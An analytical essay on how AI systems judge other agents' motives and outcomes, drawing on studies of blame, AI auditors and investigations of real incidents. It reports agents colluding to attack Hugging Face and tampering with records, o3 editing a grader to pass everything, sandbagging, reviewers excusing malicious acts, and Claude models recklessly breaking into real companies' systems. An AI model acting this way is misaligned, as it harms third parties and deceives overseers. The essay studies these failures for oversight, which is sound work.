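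These findings describe how people judge, and an AI judge needs a separate reason to judge the same way. When it is choosing a partner, it has a reason to consider intentions, because they help to predict behaviour. Victims in the stories have no such reason to rely more heavily on outcomes, since they learn nothing extra from being hurt about why the other person acted. If a buyer's agent has learned this pattern from human writing, its developer may want to correct it.

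### Who learns from a sanction

A sanction can teach only if something learns from it. A human clerk who is reprimanded for sending a bad file can remember the reprimand and be more careful the next day. The supplier's agent may be one copy of a model that handles a single order and then stops, while thousands of other copies carry on with no record of what happened. A marketplace that uses sanctions to teach therefore has to decide who or what should receive them.

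| Possible target | What it can change | Why the lesson may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The running instance, one copy of the model at work on a task | How it handles the rest of the task | It may keep no memory afterwards |
| The model, the trained network that all the copies share | How every copy behaves | It changes only if somebody retrains it |
| The developer, which trained the model | The training and the tests before release | One marketplace's fines may be too small to matter |
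| The operator, which is the supplier in this case | The agent's instructions, tools and checks | It may be unable to retrain a model it rents |

The best target depends on what went wrong. If the agent garbled the file because it had no checking tool, the supplier can add one the same day, so the marketplace should fine the supplier. If the supplier told its agent to alter the measurements, the marketplace should again fine the supplier, and by more than the supplier hoped to gain. If the agent altered the file against its instructions, the supplier can switch to another model, but only the developer can fix the problem for all its customers. A report to the developer might do more good than a fine on one supplier. The supplier could also pass the fine on to the developer, if their contract allows it.

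Suspending only the running instance would achieve little in any of these cases, since identical copies would remain. Correcting the instance can still help during a long order. A language model told that line 40 was wrong can check the remaining lines, even if it forgets the correction once the order is complete.

The same problem affects partner choice. The buyer needs to predict the behaviour of the combination of model, instructions and tools that will produce the next file. A buyer that tracks only the agent's name will trust a saboteur that has changed its name and keep avoiding a supplier that has replaced its faulty model. The right response to a single bad file may therefore be to avoid the combination that produced it and fine the company that chose that combination.

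### How people judge machines

People already judge machines, and some of their judgements depend on who could learn from them. For *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 people each read one of 12 versions of a story in which Jarvis uses a fertiliser on a farm and pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that made its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Depending on the weather, the fertiliser either became diluted or made many people ill.

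What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect on blame, whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. Participants were about as willing to say the robot knew about the pollution as to say the employee did. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm.

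Stuart and Kneer suggest that after serious harm, people may look past the machine for the human who is really responsible, so they can tell that person to behave differently. They warn that using human blame to train robots could therefore be dangerous, because a robot could learn to prefer actions that do more harm. The evidence is thin, because each version had only about 43 participants and the difference for the robot that knew was only just statistically significant.

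César Hidalgo and colleagues draw a sharper contrast in *How Humans Judge Machines*, arguing that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, describe earlier research similarly, but they contrast intentions with actions. They say that people judge machines more simply partly because moral justifications for a machine's actions come to mind less readily. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Stuart and Kneer's results, in which a robot's knowledge mattered greatly and a worse outcome lowered blame. Both patterns may be real, since the studies asked about different situations and knowledge is not the same as motive.

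Even if people judge machines more simply, machines have little reason to judge one another that way. An AI judge may be able to learn from a log why an agent acted, which someone reading a short story about a robot cannot do. Ignoring the reasons can also produce bad verdicts. Pires and Santos built a mathematical model in which humans rate one another partly by whom they help, but rate an artificial agent only by whether it helps. An artificial agent that refuses to help a known cheat gets the same bad mark as one that refuses to help an honest partner. A marketplace that used this rule would lower the buyer's rating for turning away a saboteur.

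Human opinion still matters for legitimacy. Suppliers may not accept a marketplace if their staff find its verdicts unfair, even if those verdicts predict behaviour well. That is a reason to explain verdicts and allow appeals, and perhaps to avoid penalties that most people would reject.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes a short passage about other AI agents. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous too, but it can treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial or acting with "ill intent". This resembles judging by intentions, specifically for partner choice, because suspicion changes how Claude deals with an agent without punishing it. The passage has no rule for an honest agent that causes harm by accident.

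Anthropic wants Claude to consider motives when deciding how to treat an agent and reliability when deciding what to believe, which is close to letting the purpose of the judgement decide. Claude can trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. When Claude directs other copies of itself, it should treat what they send back as information, not instructions. Anthropic also wants Claude to use the same values and judgement with AI systems as with humans in the same roles, while allowing for relevant differences, so its approach is at odds with a simpler rule for machines.

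OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a new version organised around five values, one of which is minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Of the four positions, this comes closest to a standard of care, but OpenAI applies it to the model's own actions, not to its judgements of other agents. A judge that applied the same rule would consider whether the supplier's agent could have foreseen the scrap.

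The new version also has a section on human oversight. It says a model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). An agent that behaved this way would be easier to teach because it would tell the judge about a bad conversion itself.

The earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorted risks by their cause. A model might pursue the wrong goal, make a mistake in pursuing the right one, or do harm because somebody instructed it to. OpenAI listed different remedies for each. A marketplace would likewise need different remedies for an agent that sabotages on its own initiative, one that accidentally garbles a file, and one that follows a dishonest supplier's orders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the earlier and later versions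 similar in philosophy and practice, although the classification of risks changed.

Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### When one response has several purposes

A judge cannot always separate its purposes. Suspending a supplier protects buyers from its next file, but it also penalises the supplier by costing it money. Martin and Cushman note that the threat of leaving can make a partner behave better. In their game, 13 of 27 rollers chose the selfish die when responders could leave, compared with 23 of 28 when responders could only add or take money.

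That comparison is not a fair test of punishment, because the rewards and penalties were so unlikely. The selfish die earned a roller 67 cents more than the fair die on average. The largest reward and the largest penalty differed by $4, but with a one-in-twelve chance of either, that difference was worth only 33 cents on average. Even the harshest responder could not have made the fair die more profitable than the selfish one. Martin and Cushman also suggest that the small payments may have weakened the rollers' own wish to be fair.

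If the risk of a buyer leaving also influences suppliers' behaviour, a buyer that forgives every accident gives them less reason to prevent accidents. The buyer could still order from a careless supplier that means well, but insist on a check first. A marketplace can use each response for a separate purpose. It could suspend a failed saboteur without charging compensation, or fine the supplier of a garbled file and let that supplier continue after adding a check. It could arrange compensation for a network fault without suspending anyone.

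A monitor has another purpose, to stop harm before it happens, so it cannot wait for the outcome. It can often act before anyone has worked out the motive. If it detects impossible measurements in an outgoing file, it should hold the file back whether the agent altered them deliberately or garbled them by accident. The motive matters afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to let the agent continue.

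Someone who believes offenders should get the punishment they deserve will object that what a saboteur deserves depends on what it did, not on what the judge hopes to achieve. A defender of the purpose view can reply that giving offenders what they deserve is one possible purpose, and that it is hard to justify for an AI agent that may be unable to deserve anything. This reply is weaker when the sanction falls on the people who built or ran the agent, since they can deserve punishment and can also be punished unfairly.

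A more practical worry is that a judge could choose its purpose after seeing the case. It could fine a rival's agent for an accident to teach it to be more careful, then excuse a favoured supplier's identical accident because it is weak evidence of future behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good judgement over fixed rules, but it accepts that clear rules make sense when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. A marketplace could adopt such a rule by announcing in advance the purpose of each sanction and the evidence that will count towards it.

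## How well AI systems read other agents' motives

A buyer that drops suppliers for their bad intentions has to read those intentions correctly. In the low-benefit version of the noisy prisoner's dilemma, cooperation could survive only if players misread a partner's choice no more than about 11 per cent of the time. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent figure for AI systems. There also appears to be no controlled test in which AI judges assess an AI agent under each combination of good or bad intention and good or bad outcome. In existing studies, AI systems judge fictional people, rate other AI agents on their actions alone, or search AI agents' records for misbehaviour.

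### Blame in stories

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, gave 32 language models short stories in which something bad happens. In one, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows but picks that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high. The researchers varied whether people acted deliberately and freely, could foresee and prevent the harm, and had a duty to prevent it.

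Two psychologists rated the same people, and Yu and colleagues kept the 7,639 questions on which the two agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the psychologists' answer to 58 per cent of these questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Larger open models agreed with the psychologists more often than smaller ones did.

The models do seem to use some of the right factors when assigning blame. Probes on five small open models could often detect from the activations whether a person in the story had acted deliberately or had a duty to prevent the harm, with accuracy approaching 90 per cent in the better models. Shifting the activations along the direction for either factor raised or lowered the blame a model assigned, as psychological theory predicts. Foreknowledge, which matters for judging negligence, was harder to detect.

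Every story in the test ends badly, so the test cannot show how much the outcome counts. "Intention" here also means only doing the act on purpose, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of this debate. A supplier's agent that deliberately sends a file has the intention, even if it doesn't want the buyer to lose money.

Agreement scores do not show which way the models err. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) hints at leniency. It asked people and models three questions about responsibility in a healthcare story, on a five-point scale. On two of them, models that answered without first reasoning assigned less responsibility than people did (3.66 against 3.94, and 3.23 against 3.56). Models that reasoned first were very close to the human averages, at 3.91 and 3.55. On the third question, neither group of models differed significantly from people.

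Two other studies concern judging by outcomes, though the agents in both were judging themselves. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) studied agents that save lessons from past runs and read them before the next one. It held the decision fixed and let chance determine whether the run succeeded, then tested whether the resulting lesson changed which tool a fresh session of the same model would choose. In an exploratory analysis, two of the model setups responded little to a bare instruction but still wrote lessons that let luck in the earlier run affect the next choice. A buyer's agent that keeps notes on its suppliers could make the same mistake if it responded to one network fault by writing a lasting rule against an honest supplier.

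*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) asked each agent in a pair how much of a shared good or bad result was its own doing. Agents that had taken the safer position claimed about 43 per cent of both the credit and the blame. Those in the riskier position claimed about 66 per cent of the credit and a somewhat smaller share of the blame. So the agents linked responsibility to the risk each had taken, which is closer to judging conduct than motive.

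### Agents that rate one another

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents rate other agents. In each round of their main game, a donor can pay a cost $c$ to give a recipient a larger benefit $b$. Donors and recipients then swap roles and find new partners, so no recipient can repay its donor directly. But the recipient can post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

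If agents help only those with a clean record, a donor that gives pays $c$ now and can expect $b$ in the next round. Suppose a point in the next round is worth $\gamma$ points today. Giving then pays if $\gamma b \ge c$, or

$$\gamma \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

In the main experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.99, so a good reputation was worth having. The four reasoning models never gave anything without messages, but gave between 69 and 100 per cent of the time with them.

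Most models praised donors that gave. When a donor refused, reasoning models mostly criticized it, while chat models, which answer without extended reasoning, mostly posted neutral comments. Models that did not reason first were also more lenient in the healthcare story.

A neutral comment is not an excuse, however, and raters had no accidental refusals to excuse because the donor's choice always took effect. A refusal could still have been either selfish or a punishment for a known cheat. Raters could explain that motive in a written message but not in a bare score. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told what the digits meant, and several models did worse even then.

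The ratings also worked fairly well despite lies. Two colluding agents never gave anything, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else, but with most models the honest agents still earned more. The honest agents compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept refusing to give. This can identify an agent that behaves badly many times, even if no one knows its motive.

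### The whistleblower's motives

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models about motives directly. In their story, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that never took place. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer tells nobody or reports the fraud to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. For each version, a model played 200 respondents and rated 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6. The statements covered duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. The human ratings used for comparison came from two earlier samples of 125 and 742 people.

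When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Google's open model Gemma 4 12B rated concern for others higher than people did and self-interest lower, each by about 0.9 to 1.2 points. It rated intent to harm 0.5 to 1 point lower than people did, whether or not Dr Bauer reported anything.

Four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) judged Dr Bauer's motives for reporting the fraud more favorably than people did. They rated concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher, self-interest 0.10 to 1.46 points lower and intent to harm 0.08 to 1.71 points lower. Their ratings of duty were within 0.4 points of people's, except when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper, where they were 0.47 to 1.21 points higher. Three of the four models answered without reasoning first, and Opus reasoned only at a low setting, so the gap might be smaller for models that think longer.

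The models did not rate everyone favorably. When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma gave lower ratings than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others.

A model might rate malice low because it finds little sign of malice, or because its training has taught it not to accuse a whistleblower. To separate these explanations, Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with its activations:

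1. They wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, which differed only in the motive stated.
2. For each motive, they trained a probe to recognize the texts that stated it from Gemma's activations.
3. They applied the probe to the story at the point where Gemma was about to give its rating.
4. They put the probe's reading and the rating on a common scale. A value of 1 is the average for texts that state the motive, and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite.

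A rating that differed from the probe's reading would suggest that Gemma was withholding something, if the rating was lower, or adding something, if it was higher.

| Motive | Told the compliance office: probe | Told the compliance office: rating | Told the authorities: probe | Told the authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
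| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The ratings of duty and concern for others were well above the probe's readings. For self-interest and intent to harm, the differences were small enough to be chance. Gemma apparently had little suspicion to hide. The probe could have detected a suspicion, since its reading for intent to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt.

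Still, a probe detects one pattern in the activations, and Gemma may represent motives in other ways. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so it cannot show whether the Claude models' ratings have the same cause.

In another test, Gemma explained someone's behaviour in its own words. Stephan, who works for an insurance company, finds out that some of his colleagues have been misleading customers, and either says nothing or reports them. In an earlier study, 201 people wrote down why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on the ending, 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of their answers included a hostile motive, such as revenge or a wish to embarrass the colleagues. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each ending, and 0 to 1 per cent of its answers included a hostile motive.

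When Wu and Shi then added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against the colleagues, the share of hostile explanations rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. With a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair, the share stayed between 0 and 7 per cent. Gemma can therefore attribute malice readily, but seldom does unless the story includes a reason for it. A judge like Gemma might not consider sabotage by the supplier's agent until someone mentions that the supplier also sells replacement parts.

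Stephan is fictional, however, and has no true motive, so the test shows a difference from human judgement, not an error rate. Whether that difference would be a mistake about real agents depends on how common malice is among them. As an invented example, suppose a judge finds a log entry that is four times as likely under sabotage as under an honest mistake. If it previously thought 1 per cent of bad files were sabotage, it should now put the chance at about 4 per cent. If it previously thought 10 per cent were, it should now say about 31 per cent. A judge should therefore learn the local rate of sabotage and not rely on the first explanation that comes to mind.

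These stories were also about people, most of whom were doing something admirable, so the results may not carry over to an AI agent that has caused a $40,000 loss.

### Reviewing the Hugging Face attack

In a real incident in July 2026, AI systems had to read other AI agents' motives. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They mainly wanted clues about how to fool the program that scored their exercises.

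METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its staff and one person from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

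METR found that these reviewers often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a false description that made the change look harmless. The first reviewer's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reviewer to look again, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board and, as far as it knew, might have had approval from the repository's owner. But the message board consisted of the other agents in the attack, and their approval did not excuse the change.

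The whistleblower study does not explain this mistake. Gemma had no sign of a grudge until someone added one, but these reviewers had the stolen credentials and the false description in front of them. They could also read the reasoning of the agents they were judging, which is better evidence than a buyer's agent would ever get. That access may have contributed to the mistake, because a transcript is largely an agent's own account of why each step makes sense, and a reviewer may have read much of it before reaching the theft.

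Favouritism is another possible explanation, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no specific evidence that the reviewers lied or deliberately played anything down, but could not rule it out.

This was an investigation, not an experiment, so it did not measure how often the reviewers were too kind. One reviewer also overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR suspected that the reviewers exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attack was, too. Some of the attacking agents had tampered with their own records to try to deceive the scorer, though the tampering the investigators found was small and obvious. The investigators thought a reasonable human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' mistakes. Changing the instructions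 helped somewhat.

### Catching an act and naming its motive

AI systems do better when they only have to decide whether an agent misbehaved. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, as auditors of agent transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. Some transcripts contained reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and others contained sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging.

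In one of the transcripts, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program for a coding contest. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, edited the scoring function to pass every submission, and wrote in its chain of thought that this would give it a perfect score. Every auditor agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking.

An auditor could have caught o3 without reading its chain of thought, because the edit broke the rules whatever the reason for it. Sandbagging is harder to detect because a poor result looks much the same whether an agent failed on purpose or lacked the ability. The difference between nearly all and 80 per cent fits this explanation but does not prove it. Researchers usually create sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. An agent that chose to underperform on its own might leave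 different traces.

Identifying an agent's motive is harder than detecting what it did. If the supplier's agent changed a measurement from 12.50 to 12.05 millimetres, an auditor could flag the change by comparing the two files. The auditor would need more evidence to tell whether the agent wanted the part to fail, believed it was correcting a typing error or was following its operator's orders. Developers also have few reliable examples for testing an AI judge, because the true motive is hard for anyone to establish afterwards. In the Hugging Face investigation, the reviewers found the malicious code submission but then misdescribed it, and an auditing score based on detection alone would count that as a success.

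Even good detection produces many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agent runs involve sandbagging. An auditor with the accuracy that Hall and Thompson found would catch 80 of them but also flag 495 of the 9,900 innocent runs. Only 14 per cent of the flagged runs would involve sandbagging, so a marketplace that suspended every flagged agent would mostly be punishing honest suppliers.

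Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are more useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is than for catching every case. If $p$ is the true share of guilty runs, the share that the auditor flags is

$$0.8p + 0.05(1 - p)$$

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75 per cent of runs, and solving for $p$ gives the true figure of 1 per cent. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 5.5 per cent, the same number of flags would mean only about 0.3 per cent of runs were guilty. The estimate also can't be used to identify which supplier to suspend.

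### Guessing what others want

In games, researchers can check an AI system's guesses about other players because they assign the hidden roles themselves. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with six players. Five of them get the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, gets a related word, such as "apple". Nobody is told who the spy is, so even the spy has to work it out. Each player describes its word in a sentence, and then everyone votes to eliminate a suspect. The spy wins if it is one of the last two players or if the votes keep ending in ties.

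Agents that reasoned only from the descriptions won 9.58 per cent of their games as the spy. Those that first guessed every player's role won 13.75 per cent, and those that also used a program to check their logic won 17.08 per cent. So making the guesses about other players explicit helped. If each vote eliminated a player at random, a spy would survive to the last two in a third of games. All three figures are well below that, so the other players were evidently quite good at identifying the spy.

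This is only a small part of reading motives. The spy's "intention" is a role assigned by a card, and the rules forbid lying, whereas a saboteur would lie. The models were also from the older GPT-4o generation.

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend theory of mind. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tested whether using it helps agents work together. Three agents had to deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each agent was instructed to write down what it expected the others to do. This sometimes improved coordination among stronger models, but weaker ones often predicted wrongly and got in each other's way. These models were also old, the newest being from the same generation as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models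 may well do better.

Language models now pass many standard tests of theory of mind. Wu and Shi point out that these tests use direct questions about a mental state, whereas a judge often has to think of the possibility unprompted. Gemma could describe a grudge when the story contained one, but rarely suggested one itself. A model could therefore score well on theory of mind and still judge the supplier's agent poorly.

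### When the errors lean towards charity

In the whistleblower study and the Hugging Face investigation, the models tended to judge others charitably. They named fewer hostile motives than people did, or excused an act that was plainly hostile. Models are not always charitable, however. Gemma judged the physician who kept quiet more harshly than people did, reasoning models readily criticized donors that refused to give, and the models that Liu and colleagues tested often became less cooperative as their record of past rounds grew longer.

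The direction matters because the two kinds of error do different amounts of damage. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, let $f$ be the share of cooperative choices that the players misread as defection, and let $m$ be the share of defections that they misread as cooperation. As before, $L$ is what a player loses per round when cooperation ends. If both players see the same readings and stop cooperating for good after the first apparent defection, cooperation holds when

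$$\tfrac{7}{8}\,L\,(1-f)(1-f-m) \;\ge\; 1.5\left[1 - \tfrac{7}{8}(1-f)^2\right]$$

With the low benefit, a judge that never accuses a cooperator can miss up to 71 per cent of defections before cooperation fails. A judge that catches every defection can wrongly accuse cooperators only about 13 per cent of the time before the same happens. With the high benefit, these limits rise to about 95 and 47 per cent. In this game, a charitable judge does much less damage than a suspicious one, because a false accusation ends a profitable relationship while a missed defection does little harm.

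That result holds only if the stakes are small and the other player cares about future rounds. A judge that misses most sabotage will not deter a saboteur that needs to succeed only once or does not mind losing the buyer's business. Charity may therefore be tolerable in a buyer's agent that places many small orders, but it is dangerous in a monitor that has to stop an attack on servers.

Telling such a monitor to be more suspicious might not fix it. Wu and Shi could raise Gemma's ratings of malice to the human level by altering its activations, but this also raised its ratings of concern for others, which were already too high. They warn that making a model report more malice, without changing what it detects, would only add a second bias. A monitor with that bias would flag more agents without being any better at distinguishing saboteurs from the rest.

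## What closer investigation of intent adds

The AI reviewers that misread the Hugging Face attack worked mostly from transcripts. A developer investigating its own model can also stop the model partway through a transcript to ask it questions, rerun it with different evidence, and examine its activations. Anthropic did all of this in 2026 after several of its Claude models broke into real companies' systems, and it changed its mind about why they had done so.

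### The same break-ins, judged twice

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three incidents that each happened during an exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

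Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the text, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It attacked that company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a password or key that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It looked for a replacement and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped after recognising a real company's name.

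Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models had been misinformed about the internet, and in their reasoning they mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise. In July, Opus 4.7 seemed to be the worst case because it did the most serious damage and was the only model to continue after learning that its target was probably real. The research model, the newest of the three, looked best because it had stopped on its own.

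Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that reading. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now found biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify what it was already doing, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 was now the most worrying of the three, and the research model's decision to stop looked like luck.

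Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. That model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then broke into a third party's system. Anthropic has studied this case less closely and considers it less worrying than the others, largely because the model tried to stop.

### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

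Anthropic started with the models' chains of thought. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's bot protection seemed like the real internet. It next reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. On a quick reading, this looks like an honest mistake.

To find out whether the mistake was reasonable, Anthropic showed each result Mythos 5 had received to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1 per cent as real. It treated 72 per cent as simulated and did not address whether the rest were real.

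Some of that gap may be reasonable, because the prompt had told the original model, but not its copies, that it had no internet access. But one sentence in a prompt should carry less weight as hundreds of results contradict it. Mythos 5 also never ran a systematic test of whether the internet was real. The research model did run tests, and while it was deciding, it called 31 per cent of its evidence real, compared with 66 per cent for its copies.

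Anthropic also cut the transcripts off at various points and inserted a question from a person. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, out of nearly 1,900, only about 15 per cent did. Mythos 5 was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm if the question promised that its operators would not read the answer (27 per cent against 13). When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

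Opus 4.7 said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. But when asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, it always admitted that it had no permission.

These answers are hard to interpret because they depend on how the question is worded. Asking who gave permission may be what first makes a model think about permission. Opus 4.7's concession therefore shows that it could have worked out that it had no permission, which is evidence of carelessness, but not that it knew this during the attack.

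### Rerunning the agent with different evidence

Resampling relies less on a model's account of itself than questioning the model or reading its chain of thought does. Investigators take a transcript up to a chosen point, change something in it, let the model continue many times, and count how often it still takes the harmful action. The behavioural test of intention by Ward and colleagues is similar, but it fixes an outcome in advance, whereas Anthropic mostly changed what the model had reason to believe.

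| Model and what Anthropic counted | Change to the transcript | Share of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 acts outside its test environment | None | about 45% |
| | Signs that the internet is real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 uploads the package by its original route | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 interacts with the real company's site | None | 69% |
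| | A record showing that the business is years old | 67% |
| | A banner on the site saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model stops within ten actions | None | 5.5% |
| | The company's name replaced with a fictional one | 0% |
| | A statement that the target is real, placed in the model's own reasoning | 100% |

The signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say that the target might be real (in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent), but it went ahead just as often. This is the best evidence that it was reckless, since it could recognise a risk to real people and carry on. However, the single unambiguous line stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so instead. An agent that was trying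 to hurt real companies would have had no reason to stop. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been neither honestly mistaken nor malicious.

Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It mostly stopped when it was shown that it lacked permission. It continued in 23 per cent of reruns, and in nearly all of those it only read pages or data.

The research model's figures show how much luck can affect a judgement that is supposed to be about intentions. In July, Anthropic gave the model credit for stopping, but in 94.5 per cent of reruns it did not stop within the next ten actions. It might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 68 per cent chance of stopping within 200 actions. If the same reasoning kept leading it to the same conclusion, it might never have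 stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

In another test, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the exercise had broken down. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of losing its target. A supplier that doesn't want its agent to send a bad file should likewise give the agent an acceptable way to report that it cannot send a good one.

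Resampling also showed that a model's own recent actions can outweigh its instructions. When the last thing Mythos 5 read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped in 90 per cent of reruns. This fell to 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder.

The method has three weaknesses. An inserted line may look odd to the model, and a rerun that starts halfway through an attack already contains the model's bad behaviour. In the longer reruns, another Claude model also had to invent the responses from outside systems, because attacking the real systems again would have been unsafe.

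### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also used two tools to compare what the models wrote with their activations. One turns activations into a descriptive paragraph. The other measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the first tool's output described something as real, though the text expressed no doubt that the environment was simulated. With the second tool, Anthropic found slightly more signs of uncertainty in sentences that called the environment simulated than in comparable text.

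This could mean that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. But the first tool can produce false descriptions, and one such as "building a justification" may only summarise text in which the model was openly arguing its case. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive by themselves. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to be widely convincing. A supplier accused of sabotage could probably dispute a description generated from activations more easily than a set of reruns in which its agent kept altering files.

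### Three verdicts on similar acts

All three models broke into real systems, and a judge that looked only at the damage would probably have ranked Opus 4.7 first, as Anthropic did in July. The investigation produced a different ranking and suggests a different remedy for each model. Opus 4.7 needed clear instructions about what it was allowed to attack. The research model needed a way to give up, but it also misread its evidence. Mythos 5 is harder to fix with instructions because a reminder soon lost much of its effect.

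Training is another possible remedy. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some training tasks that teach a model to respect limits and accept failure, partly because the model was more pleasant to use without them. It now thinks this was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. A judge interested only in Mythos 5's motives would have missed that decision, the part the developer can most easily change.

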